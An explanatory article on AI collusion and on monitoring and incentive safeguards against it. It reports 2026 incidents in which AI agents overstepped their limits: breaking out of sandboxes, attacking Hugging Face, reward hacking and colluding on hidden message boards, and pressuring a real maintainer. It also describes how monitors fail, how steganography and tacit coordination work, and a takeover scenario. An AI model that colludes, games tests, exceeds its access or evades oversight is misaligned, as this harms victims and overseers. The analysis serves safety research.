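# Monitoring communication and separating incentives as safeguards against AI collusion

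## How coordination makes AI power-seeking more dangerous

Several AI systems acting together can gain power that none could gain alone. Two safeguards address this danger. Monitoring communication means restricting and watching what the systems send to one another. Separating incentives means giving them aims or rewards such that at least some of them would lose by joining in misconduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

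### Agents, instances and collusion

An agent is an AI model that has tools and a task and can take many steps on its own. Unlike a model that answers a single prompt, an agent runs in a loop, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe as planning a step, acting through the available tools, observing the result and repeating. An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A single model can therefore be at work in thousands of places, with separate tasks and no intended way for the copies to contact each other.

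Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "collude" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying human-like intent. In this sense, an agent plans if it produces outputs that people would associate with planning had a person produced them.

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence that the people responsible for an AI did not intend it to have. People usually expect it because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith (2021) built his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* on this point. Agents that plan well and understand their surroundings will tend to have a reason to acquire power whatever their objectives are. They may also work against the people trying to clean up the damage, unlike a crashed plane or a contaminated site.

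Coordination is several AI systems fitting their actions together, and people usually don't object to it. Developers train agents to do parts of a larger job under another agent's direction, and they want more of this because it lets them delegate bigger tasks. Collusion is coordination that serves the AI systems' own ends against the wishes of the people they work for. Those ends can be small, such as getting a high score on a test.

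Coordination can be harmful without being collusive. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage by splitting the campaign into harmless-looking pieces for separate instances. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses the case. The instances did serious damage together, but they were acting for the people instructing them, so this was misuse. Whether an exchange is collusive also depends on its setting, since one agent asking another for help is teamwork on a shared project but collusion in a test that each was meant to take alone.

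Researchers define collusion differently. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, define it as undesired cooperation. Foxabbott and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that this definition requires intention. A rule that required proof of intent would exempt agents that drifted during training into a harmful pattern no human or AI had planned. Ignoring intent, however, risks penalising ordinary cooperation, and Idowu and colleagues warn that agents under such a rule could become too cautious to do the teamwork their developers wanted.

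### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) provides the most widely used classification of failures involving multiple AI agents. It sorts them by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In one experiment, two language models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. The base models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The experimenters then trained one model to pull over to the right, following American rules, and the other to yield to the left, following Indian conventions. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations.

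Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents shared a codebase but had conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

Collusion is successful cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete or work independently. Hammond and colleagues define it more broadly than competition law does. Their definition includes legal conduct, simple systems for which it may make no sense to speak of intent, and agents that shared a goal from the start. Including agents with a shared goal departs from the economics of cartels, where members are rivals and each could profit by cheating the others. Copies of one AI model may have no such rivalry that safeguards could exploit.

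Better AI probably won't eliminate collusion. Miscoordination should become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other, but Hammond and colleagues note that conflict and collusion could get worse as systems become more capable, because those problems come from the agents' goals.

The taxonomy also shows why both safeguards have drawbacks. A monitor has to restrict free communication, which is the standard remedy for miscoordination. Separating incentives gives agents different aims, which makes collusion harder but conflict more likely. Anderson describes the tension in terms of training, where developers want agents that stay on their own task when a group tries to recruit them, but not agents so attached to the task that they take extreme action to finish it.

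### When going rogue is the better option

An AI will not necessarily try to grab power just because power is useful. In the second essay of his later series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that discussions of AI risk, including his own earlier work, often left this step vague. An AI first has to be able to make plans and carry them out. It also has to care about outcomes over a long enough period for power to be useful; an agent with ten minutes left on a coding task has little time to use stolen computers. Even then, he argues, it goes rogue only if its best rogue option serves its aims better than its best non-rogue option.

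The AI weighs how satisfied it is with behaving against the appeal of going rogue. That appeal depends on how much it wants the power it would get (Carlsmith calls this ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (inhibition), how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion), and how likely it thinks success is. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million and thinks she has about a 50% chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how she feels about lying and stealing, what life on the run would be like, and how much she fears getting caught, all of which employers can try to influence.

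Older arguments about AI takeover had little need to consider an AI's aversion to failure, because they imagined a single superintelligent system so far ahead of everyone else that it could hardly fail. Inhibitions also mattered less, since an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that it does not mind taking. Carlsmith points out that a set of AIs that could easily coordinate would be in much the same position. Coordination can therefore give fairly ordinary agents the chance of success that older arguments attributed only to a superintelligence.

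Someone who predicts trouble from several AIs coordinating also has to explain why all the necessary ones are misaligned, how they coordinate, why coordinating is in their interest, and why they prefer this coalition to one that includes humans. Carlsmith distinguishes two motives for joining. The AIs may share the same long-term goals, or they may want different things and strike a deal. He counts each copy of the weights as a separate AI, and thinks copies of one model are more likely than unrelated models to share goals. But each copy might still want power for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist.

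He also names two safeguards aimed specifically at coordination: monitoring communications and trying to ensure that AIs have suitably different incentives.

### One against ten

Having allies can make a grab for power more attractive to an agent than behaving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent values behaving at 1, a successful grab for power at 10 and a failed one at 0. Alone it has a 1% chance of success, so the attempt is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, far less than behaving. With a hundred allies the chance is 40%, so the attempt is worth 4, which is more than behaving. The agent's aims are the same in both cases. A safety test that examined the agent alone could have found nothing wrong.

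The two options are equally good for the agent when the chance of success is 10%. Monitoring aims to lower the chance to that level by having a person or program read agents' messages, actions or reasoning and raise an alarm. If monitors stop three out of four attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance falls from 40% to 10% and joining no longer has an advantage. Monitors therefore don't have to catch every attempt, at least if the agent's stakes are as modest as in this example.

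A system's incentives are what it stands to gain or lose, by its own aims, from each option. They affect other parts of the calculation, including the gain from joining. If the 101 agents want unrelated things and must split the prize evenly, each gets about 0.1 from success, and a 40% chance of that is worth 0.04. Joining would beat behaving only if an agent expected to get more than a quarter of the whole prize. But if all 101 have the same goal, each counts the group's success as its own, so the attempt is still worth 4 to each agent.

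Differing incentives can also lead an ally to report the plan. Suppose that each of the hundred allies has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, and that one report is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody reports is 0.98 to the hundredth power, or about 13%. The chance of success falls to roughly 5%, and the attempt is worth 0.53. A large conspiracy is therefore fragile if its members decide independently, but copies of one model may not. If either all of them would report or none would, a 2% chance of reporting lowers the chance of success only to 39.2%, and the attempt is worth 3.92.

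Another way to deter the joint attempt is to make getting caught worse. An agent that rated getting caught at −5 would value the joint attempt at exactly 1, the same as the permitted option, though Carlsmith urges great wariness about punishing AIs, for ethical as well as practical reasons. In a later essay in the series, he discusses "rewarding cooperation", which means improving the permitted option. In this example, its value would have to rise from 1 to above 4. Real agents presumably don't do this arithmetic, and Carlsmith's framework requires only that an AI give more weight to likelier outcomes.

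The calculation doesn't explain how the hundred allies come to act together. An agent can count on the 40% only if it expects the others to act. Until then, each faces its own 1% and does nothing, so a population of willing agents could go on behaving indefinitely. Something has to change their expectations, such as a message or the sight of another agent acting first. Carlsmith raises the possibility that AIs with no prior agreement would join a rebellion already under way, hoping to share in the spoils.

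### Open messages, hidden messages and tacit coordination

The most direct way for AIs to coordinate is to send open messages over a channel, which is any means by which one agent's output can reach another, intended or not. Monitoring works best here because the monitor can read the plan. It can still fail if, as Carlsmith notes, oversight is too expensive to run on every action or responds too slowly. If the monitor is an AI, it may also side with the agents it watches and approve behavior it can see is wrong.

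Agents can also hide messages inside text that looks innocent (steganography). Hammond and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to pass a secret to another while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-2 could not do it. GPT-3.5 succeeded undetected 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%, and success rates rose when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Those models are old, so the upward trend is more informative than the rates. Reading messages is weak protection against steganography. Restricting messages may work better, either by closing channels or by rewording messages in transit so that only their plain meaning remains, although Hammond and colleagues caution that watermarks, which are closely related hidden signals, have proved surprisingly robust to rewording.

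Tacit coordination needs no messages. Pricing algorithms can keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices. Instances of one model may have an even simpler way to coordinate. Because the same model produces their choices, two copies in the same situation will often do the same thing, and each could predict the other from its own inclinations. A monitor that reads only messages would miss this coordination, so it would have to look at the agents' actions or at their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers.

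Incentives can in principle reach all three routes, since they affect whether an agent wants to take part, however the invitation arrives. Cartel law offers a model because it rewards defection, which means leaving or reporting a collusive plan instead of carrying out one's part. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. The first to report would go unpunished and keep or improve its position, while later ones would benefit less, so every member would have to wonder who was about to confess.

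The offer has to be something the agent wants, which is harder to ensure than with a truck company because the goal a model learns in training may not match the reward it was scored on. An agent that cares only about the group's success also gains nothing by betraying it. Even selfish copies might stay loyal to each other. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a near-duplicate of itself could reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so if it stays loyal, the other will too. Agents that reasoned this way would not race to confess. A hundred instances of one model are therefore the hard case for both safeguards, because they are the best placed to coordinate without messages and the least likely to gain from reporting each other.

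## The OpenAI agents that built a message board in July 2026

The July 2026 incident came close to this hard case because about 95% of the agents on the message board were instances of one OpenAI model. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the roughly 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from an investigation by Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

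### Impossible tasks and a common scorer

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software, called the target, and a description of one security flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof that it broke in. ExploitGym's developers intended every target to be breakable this way, but they estimate that 30–40% are not.

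OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on July 7, some with budgets that let them run for days. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model at the time. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it. The remaining 5% or so came from GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off for the test. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched, so these shares do not establish which model was more likely to join.

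An earlier message board began on May 12, during training, when an agent that needed a protein database it couldn't reach left a note asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents soon began finding and leaving such notes. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a success, so a model that completed a task in May with the board's help became more likely to use a later one, according to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wiped the May board on July 6 while repairing the service that hosted it. The agents it launched the next day had to build a new one, but the model had probably already learned to use such boards.

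The main new board began late on July 8 with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The agent had worked out that the task was impossible, because the target discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to use. It had also noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software, so it left a request for ideas there. One agent that joined the board wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

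Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Another agent later confirmed that the method gave the right flag, and submitting it would have earned a pass. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent the next several days trying to fool it.

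Their mistake gave agents with unrelated tasks a common goal. A general way to fool the scorer would help all of them, and one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. By contrast, the 101 agents in the earlier example had little reason to join forces because they had to split a prize.

An agent that cared only about its score had nothing to lose by cheating on an impossible task, since honest work would earn it zero. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%, which fits this explanation.

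Cotra thinks that impossible tasks explain more of the behaviour than the hacking theme does. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, she cites an agent that also broke out of its environment and cheated when given a biology task without a tool it needed. She adds that the hacking theme may still have mattered because it sent agents online to look for software, which led them to the board. Nobody has rerun the test with other kinds of impossible task.

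### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The successor reasoned that it should delegate and steered other agents towards three projects: replacing impossible targets with easier ones, altering the records the scorer was expected to read, and interfering with the scoring itself. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

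The agents also created rules for sharing resources. Each resource had an owner, and other agents could call a hold to pause work on it or veto a proposed change. In one team, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It checked how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file from its copy when no one vetoed the change. The owner later returned and thanked it.

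On July 9 an agent set up a personal mailbox because the board had become too crowded to read easily, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, which let readers check that they came from the same sender as before. By the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. Signatures would also make it harder for a human overseer to break up such a group by planting false instructions, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

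The agents often failed to coordinate. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another called a hold, then found that someone had overwritten its work. Agents made confident predictions that others soon disproved, and some raised false alarms and had to apologise on the board. In a post summarised in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI acknowledged that some agents manipulated their peers by pretending to have authorisation.

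By July 13 the agents had still not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. Greenblatt and his colleagues could not tell how much of the organising helped and how much was a distraction, but they concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some experiments produced information only after the agent running them had submitted its answer and shut down, so only other agents could use it.

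### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On July 9 the founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked on the board for login credentials. The next morning an agent called 38148c found some exposed online and posted them.

This remained a side project until about 04:40 UTC on July 11, when the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. A second agent reproduced the result, and hundreds then abandoned their other projects to join. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many of them seem to have taken another agent's success as the signal to act together.

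Around 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on the company's servers. It and a few others took charge and assigned agents to separate "lanes". By OpenAI's count, agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of the agents stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on July 12, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since they saw no agents discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The attack forced the company's security team into an emergency response but did no major damage to its systems or customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

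### What the investigators could see

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to July 13. The investigation excluded the earlier boards, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had no mandate to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

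OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

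Over the three visits, the transcripts' coverage of the agents' activity on the board rose from about 30% to over 90%. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified while practising ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

A more serious weakness is that most of the analysis was done by instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because there was far too much material for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Greenblatt and his colleagues worried that this made the agents look better coordinated, or less deceptive, than they were. Claims about motives therefore deserve more caution than the dates and message counts, which are fairly reliable because they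 rest mostly on logs.

### Why agents joined

The best evidence on motives comes from 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on July 11, the hour when the most agents joined. Analysis agents tagged every reason for joining that appeared in the 100 agents' chains of thought, so one agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
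|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting its target reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning favours | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. Taken at face value, the tags suggest that most agents joined for reasons related to passing their own tests, and that only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The analysis agents also identified each agent's main motive, which was understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for roughly 30%.

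The investigators noticed none of the free-riding one would expect if self-interest were the agents' main motive. An agent could have worked only on its own task and waited for others to find a method for fooling the scorer, since the method would help it whether or not it had contributed. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a few kept to those tasks throughout, but most shared discoveries freely. They rarely traded favours explicitly.

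This is weaker evidence of generosity than it sounds, because an agent gave up very little by posting a discovery. The experiments in which agents risked their own runs are better evidence.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Several of the board's projects needed an agent to volunteer for something that might crash its run or ruin its chance of passing. On July 9 one agent agreed to try a dangerous experiment and promised to report back. It never reported back, and within ten minutes the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and had warned everyone not to repeat the test.

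Coordinators then appointed recruiters to find volunteers. The recruiters mostly approached agents with little budget left. They also used a belief, which had spread across the message board, that an agent was "poisoned" and would fail no matter what it did next if it had already seen its flag by an unintended route.

An agent called KAM1196A agreed to one such experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. A recruiter told it that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway, that the results would "save hundreds" and that it should honour its commitment. In its chain of thought, KAM1196A weighed a "gut" reluctance to throw away its remaining budget against fairness and the value to others, and decided to go ahead. Another agent with a very large budget also hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

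These agents may have thought they were giving up very little. If so, they would have needed little concern for others to volunteer, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, or three extra passes on average, and the volunteer would lose whatever chance it had left. An agent with a 50% chance would volunteer only if it valued another agent's pass at more than a sixth of its own. A poisoned agent with a 1% chance would only need to value another's pass at more than a three-hundredth of its own.

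The agent that had first proposed one series of these experiments was due to run a more ambitious version itself, but cancelled it shortly before submitting its answer. It had just estimated that the test might carry a risk of more than 20% to its own task, for a benefit it put below 5%. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents' altruism was "not absolute" and that they would accept a loss for a large benefit to the group but not for a small one.

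### Few refusals and no reports

The agents understood what OpenAI wanted. In the samples the investigators checked, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and none concluded that it was permitted. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and declined to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third found that it could send email from a compromised account and asked on the message board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a dataset. 38148c, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. The veto system could therefore restrain the group, but the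 limits were set by agents already taking part in a break-in.

No agent told a human. The investigators searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six that considered doing so. Some of these thought reporting was not part of their task, and some saw nobody to report to, although the agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email. Others posted their concerns on the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

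At the 2% chance of reporting used in the earlier example, 1,200 agents deciding independently should have produced about 24 reports. Even at a rate of one in 400, there would have been only a 5% chance of no reports. Either each agent was much less likely to report, or their choices were so closely correlated that having many agents did little to make a report more likely. Both explanations are plausible for agents running the same model with nearly identical instructions.

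### What this means for separating incentives

The incident is evidence against the idea that self-interest alone will break up a coalition. Giving agents separate scores doesn't separate their incentives if one plan can raise every score. Each agent in the incident had its own task and its own score, but the scores didn't conflict, and every agent with an impossible task needed the same thing.

The incident did not test whether rewarding agents for reporting collusion works, however. Unlike the truck maker that exposed its cartel, an agent that exposed the message board would have lost its helpers and gained no points. Nobody had given the agents a reason to report it or a place to do so. A real reward might have persuaded some of them, since the agent that cancelled its experiment was responding to risks to itself, and recruiters looked for agents with little to lose.

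Such an offer would be harder to design if agents cared about their peers. If an agent values another agent's pass at 1/300 of its own and believes the plan will let 700 others pass, it would lose the equivalent of more than two of its own passes by exposing the plan. An offer limited to its own task could give it at most one pass, so the offer would also have to benefit its peers.

Rewarding honest work looks more promising. If the test had given credit for showing that a task was impossible, the founder could have earned it on the first evening, before it had any reason to ask for help. The same rule would have covered the other agents with impossible tasks, so even an agent that cared about its peers would have had less reason to cheat for them. Nobody has tried this on these agents, and persistent agents might still have preferred to cheat.

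It is also unclear where the agents' willingness to help came from. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and the earlier boards had probably rewarded the same behaviour. If training produced this willingness, different training might weaken it, along with some of the teamwork that OpenAI wanted.

### How close this came to a takeover

Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Most of that earlier cheating was reward hacking, in which single agents found unintended ways to score well on a task within minutes or hours. The agents in the July incident pursued projects for days and passed them on when their own runs ended. They also collected internet access and other general capabilities, sometimes without a specific use in mind, and some took risks for the group.

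In her scenario, agents inside an AI company would set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running there without the company's knowledge. They would compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models as the company built them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gain control of the company, and eventually of whatever governments and armies relied on it to provide. She expected that within about six months, leading agents would be capable of setting up such a deployment.

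OpenAI describes the agents' actions more narrowly, as a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. Fortune likewise describes an extended form of reward hacking. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten quotes a similar description of the incident as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

The evidence on motives mostly supports the narrower account. Nearly all the agents in the sample wanted information about the scorer. The founder's successor sent a few agents into Hugging Face to look for a link to their targets, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. That would be odd if it had wanted power over the company for its own sake. The agents also paid little attention to people. They disguised a few malicious changes with harmless descriptions, but the investigators found hardly any reasoning about how to avoid human detection.

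On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra agreed that this indifference to people was one of the most comforting features of the case, but she doubted that it would last. The agents got their idea of the scorer from a paper. If the paper had described human reviewers, she thinks the agents would probably have tried just as ambitiously to deceive them, since the same models understand people well enough to act as therapists. This is a guess, and it is hard to test because OpenAI has deactivated the main model.

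The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra's route to takeover doesn't require agents whose goal is to rule. Agents trying to pass a test still gained access to a company's servers that nobody had intended them to have, which is power-seeking by the definition used here. Their narrow goal is more reassuring about how long they would keep seeking power, since an agent has little use for stolen access once its test is over.

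But agents can use what an earlier group left behind. On July 19, agents running a different internal model, in a separate evaluation, found keys that the July 8–13 agents had left in a shared cache and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Their activity was conspicuous enough to set off the company's alarms. Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression rather than a measurement, but by her account, much of what the agents still lack is the patience to avoid attracting attention.

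## Agents that exchanged messages on outside websites

The July message board ran on OpenAI's own systems, so outsiders learned about it only from the company and the investigators it let in. Some weeks earlier, other OpenAI agents had been leaving messages on public websites, where anyone could read them. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) described about 18,000 of these posts. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

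### Timed questions and shared answers

The agents had to look things up on the web under time limits. A task usually had five questions. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then about 43 minutes of "downtime" in which it could search and run experiments without knowing what was coming next. After that it had very little time per question, in one case 65 seconds. OpenAI meant the agents only to read the internet, but the agents found ways to write to it.

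A shared page is very useful in a test like this, because an agent can easily copy an answer in 65 seconds but often can't find one that quickly. Agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results. As in July, the agents weren't competing, so none had a reason to keep an answer private.

The first attempt was on May 11, when an agent tried to edit a public wiki other than DSE wiki. Agents first managed to write to DSE wiki on May 24, and began by posting lists of useful links. On June 16 activity jumped and they started to message each other directly. When the site's moderator began deleting pages that month, agents made backups. On June 20 one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. The wiki received its first visits from internet addresses related to OpenAI on June 21. The next day the agents stopped editing,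 after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. They returned only on July 1 and 2.

The agents named their pages after things like cashiers and construction wages, so Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) seems wrong to describe the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, takes the case as definitive proof that agents will organise like this on an entirely harmless task, which the July incident had left open. The tasks seem to have been hard because of the time limits, not because they were impossible, so giving credit for showing that a task can't be done would probably have done little here, though it might have helped in July.

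### What the logs show about OpenAI

The public logs record what the agents wrote, when they wrote it, the names they used and the addresses they wrote from. Von Arx and colleagues had to infer the rest, including who ran the agents. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Neither fact is conclusive, since anyone can pick a name and many companies rent machines from Azure. OpenAI confirmed the link on September 5 by referring to "our agents". The number of agents is still unclear because they used 3,700 different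 names, and one agent could have used several.

The most serious inference, that OpenAI knew about the wiki in June and said nothing, rests mostly on timing. The first OpenAI-related visit came a day before the agents stopped, and another 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the site on June 26. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened, though they present this as a best guess. A log of visits can't show what the visitors understood or whom they told, and the agents could have stopped because their run had ended.

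Later evidence makes it much more likely that OpenAI knew about the incident before the story broke on September 4. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had learned of it weeks earlier, which could mean June or August. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the case "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". That reads like the reason it had decided earlier not to publish. But the statement gives no date, and according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

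Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, credits the discovery to outside researchers and says no monitoring system caught the wiki. That may go too far, because if OpenAI staff were reading the site in June, something had led them there, and the logs can't show whether it was an alarm, an agent's transcript or luck.

### OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing it

OpenAI said it had already reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and that the wiki was another example. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to be covered in research publications, but had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, which called for telling the victim and the public quickly. A spokesperson said that the wiki activity was unrelated to that attack and did not belong in a report on it. Four people told Seetharaman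 and Satter that investigators who wanted a wider inquiry had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. The spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged the investigation.

Mowshowitz calls it a cover-up. He points to OpenAI's reply to a congressional letter on August 31, which left out the wiki even though he thinks question 13 clearly asked about such cases. Casar, a member of Congress who had written to OpenAI in August, found a footnote in its response that acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities" and pressed the company to say how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet.

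OpenAI's explanation makes some sense for research papers, where a second example of a known behaviour may add little, but much less for deciding whether to notify the people affected. They have the same cleanup to do whether or not the behaviour is new. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSE wiki and five other affected wikis, said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him.

The company conceded that it had to expand its disclosure practices. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

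### Messages between agents in a UK government test

A similar exchange took place in July during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but AISI had given them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

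Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the trouble came from a single Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent also deliberately exposed its own GitHub login so that others could use it, and then added written instructions. Later agents found and used what it had left. The runs were therefore not independent, so 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this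 on its own.

AISI noticed a problem on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agent's attempt on the software project triggered the alarm, and AISI seems to have found the collaboration only when it reviewed the runs afterwards. If the agents had only left each other notes on GitHub, they might not have triggered an alarm, because the test allowed them to use the internet.

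AISI then told GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and notified the users they had contacted.

### What developers and outsiders can each see

AISI could compare what its agents posted with the reasoning behind it. One agent thought it more likely than not that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet apparently concluded that the developers it was approaching were part of the test. Someone who saw only its messages would probably have assumed that it knew it was deceiving real people. Von Arx and colleagues had only the messages, so they could establish that agents shared answers, but not whether the agents thought this was allowed. They also could not have counted the agents' motives, as investigators did for the July attack.

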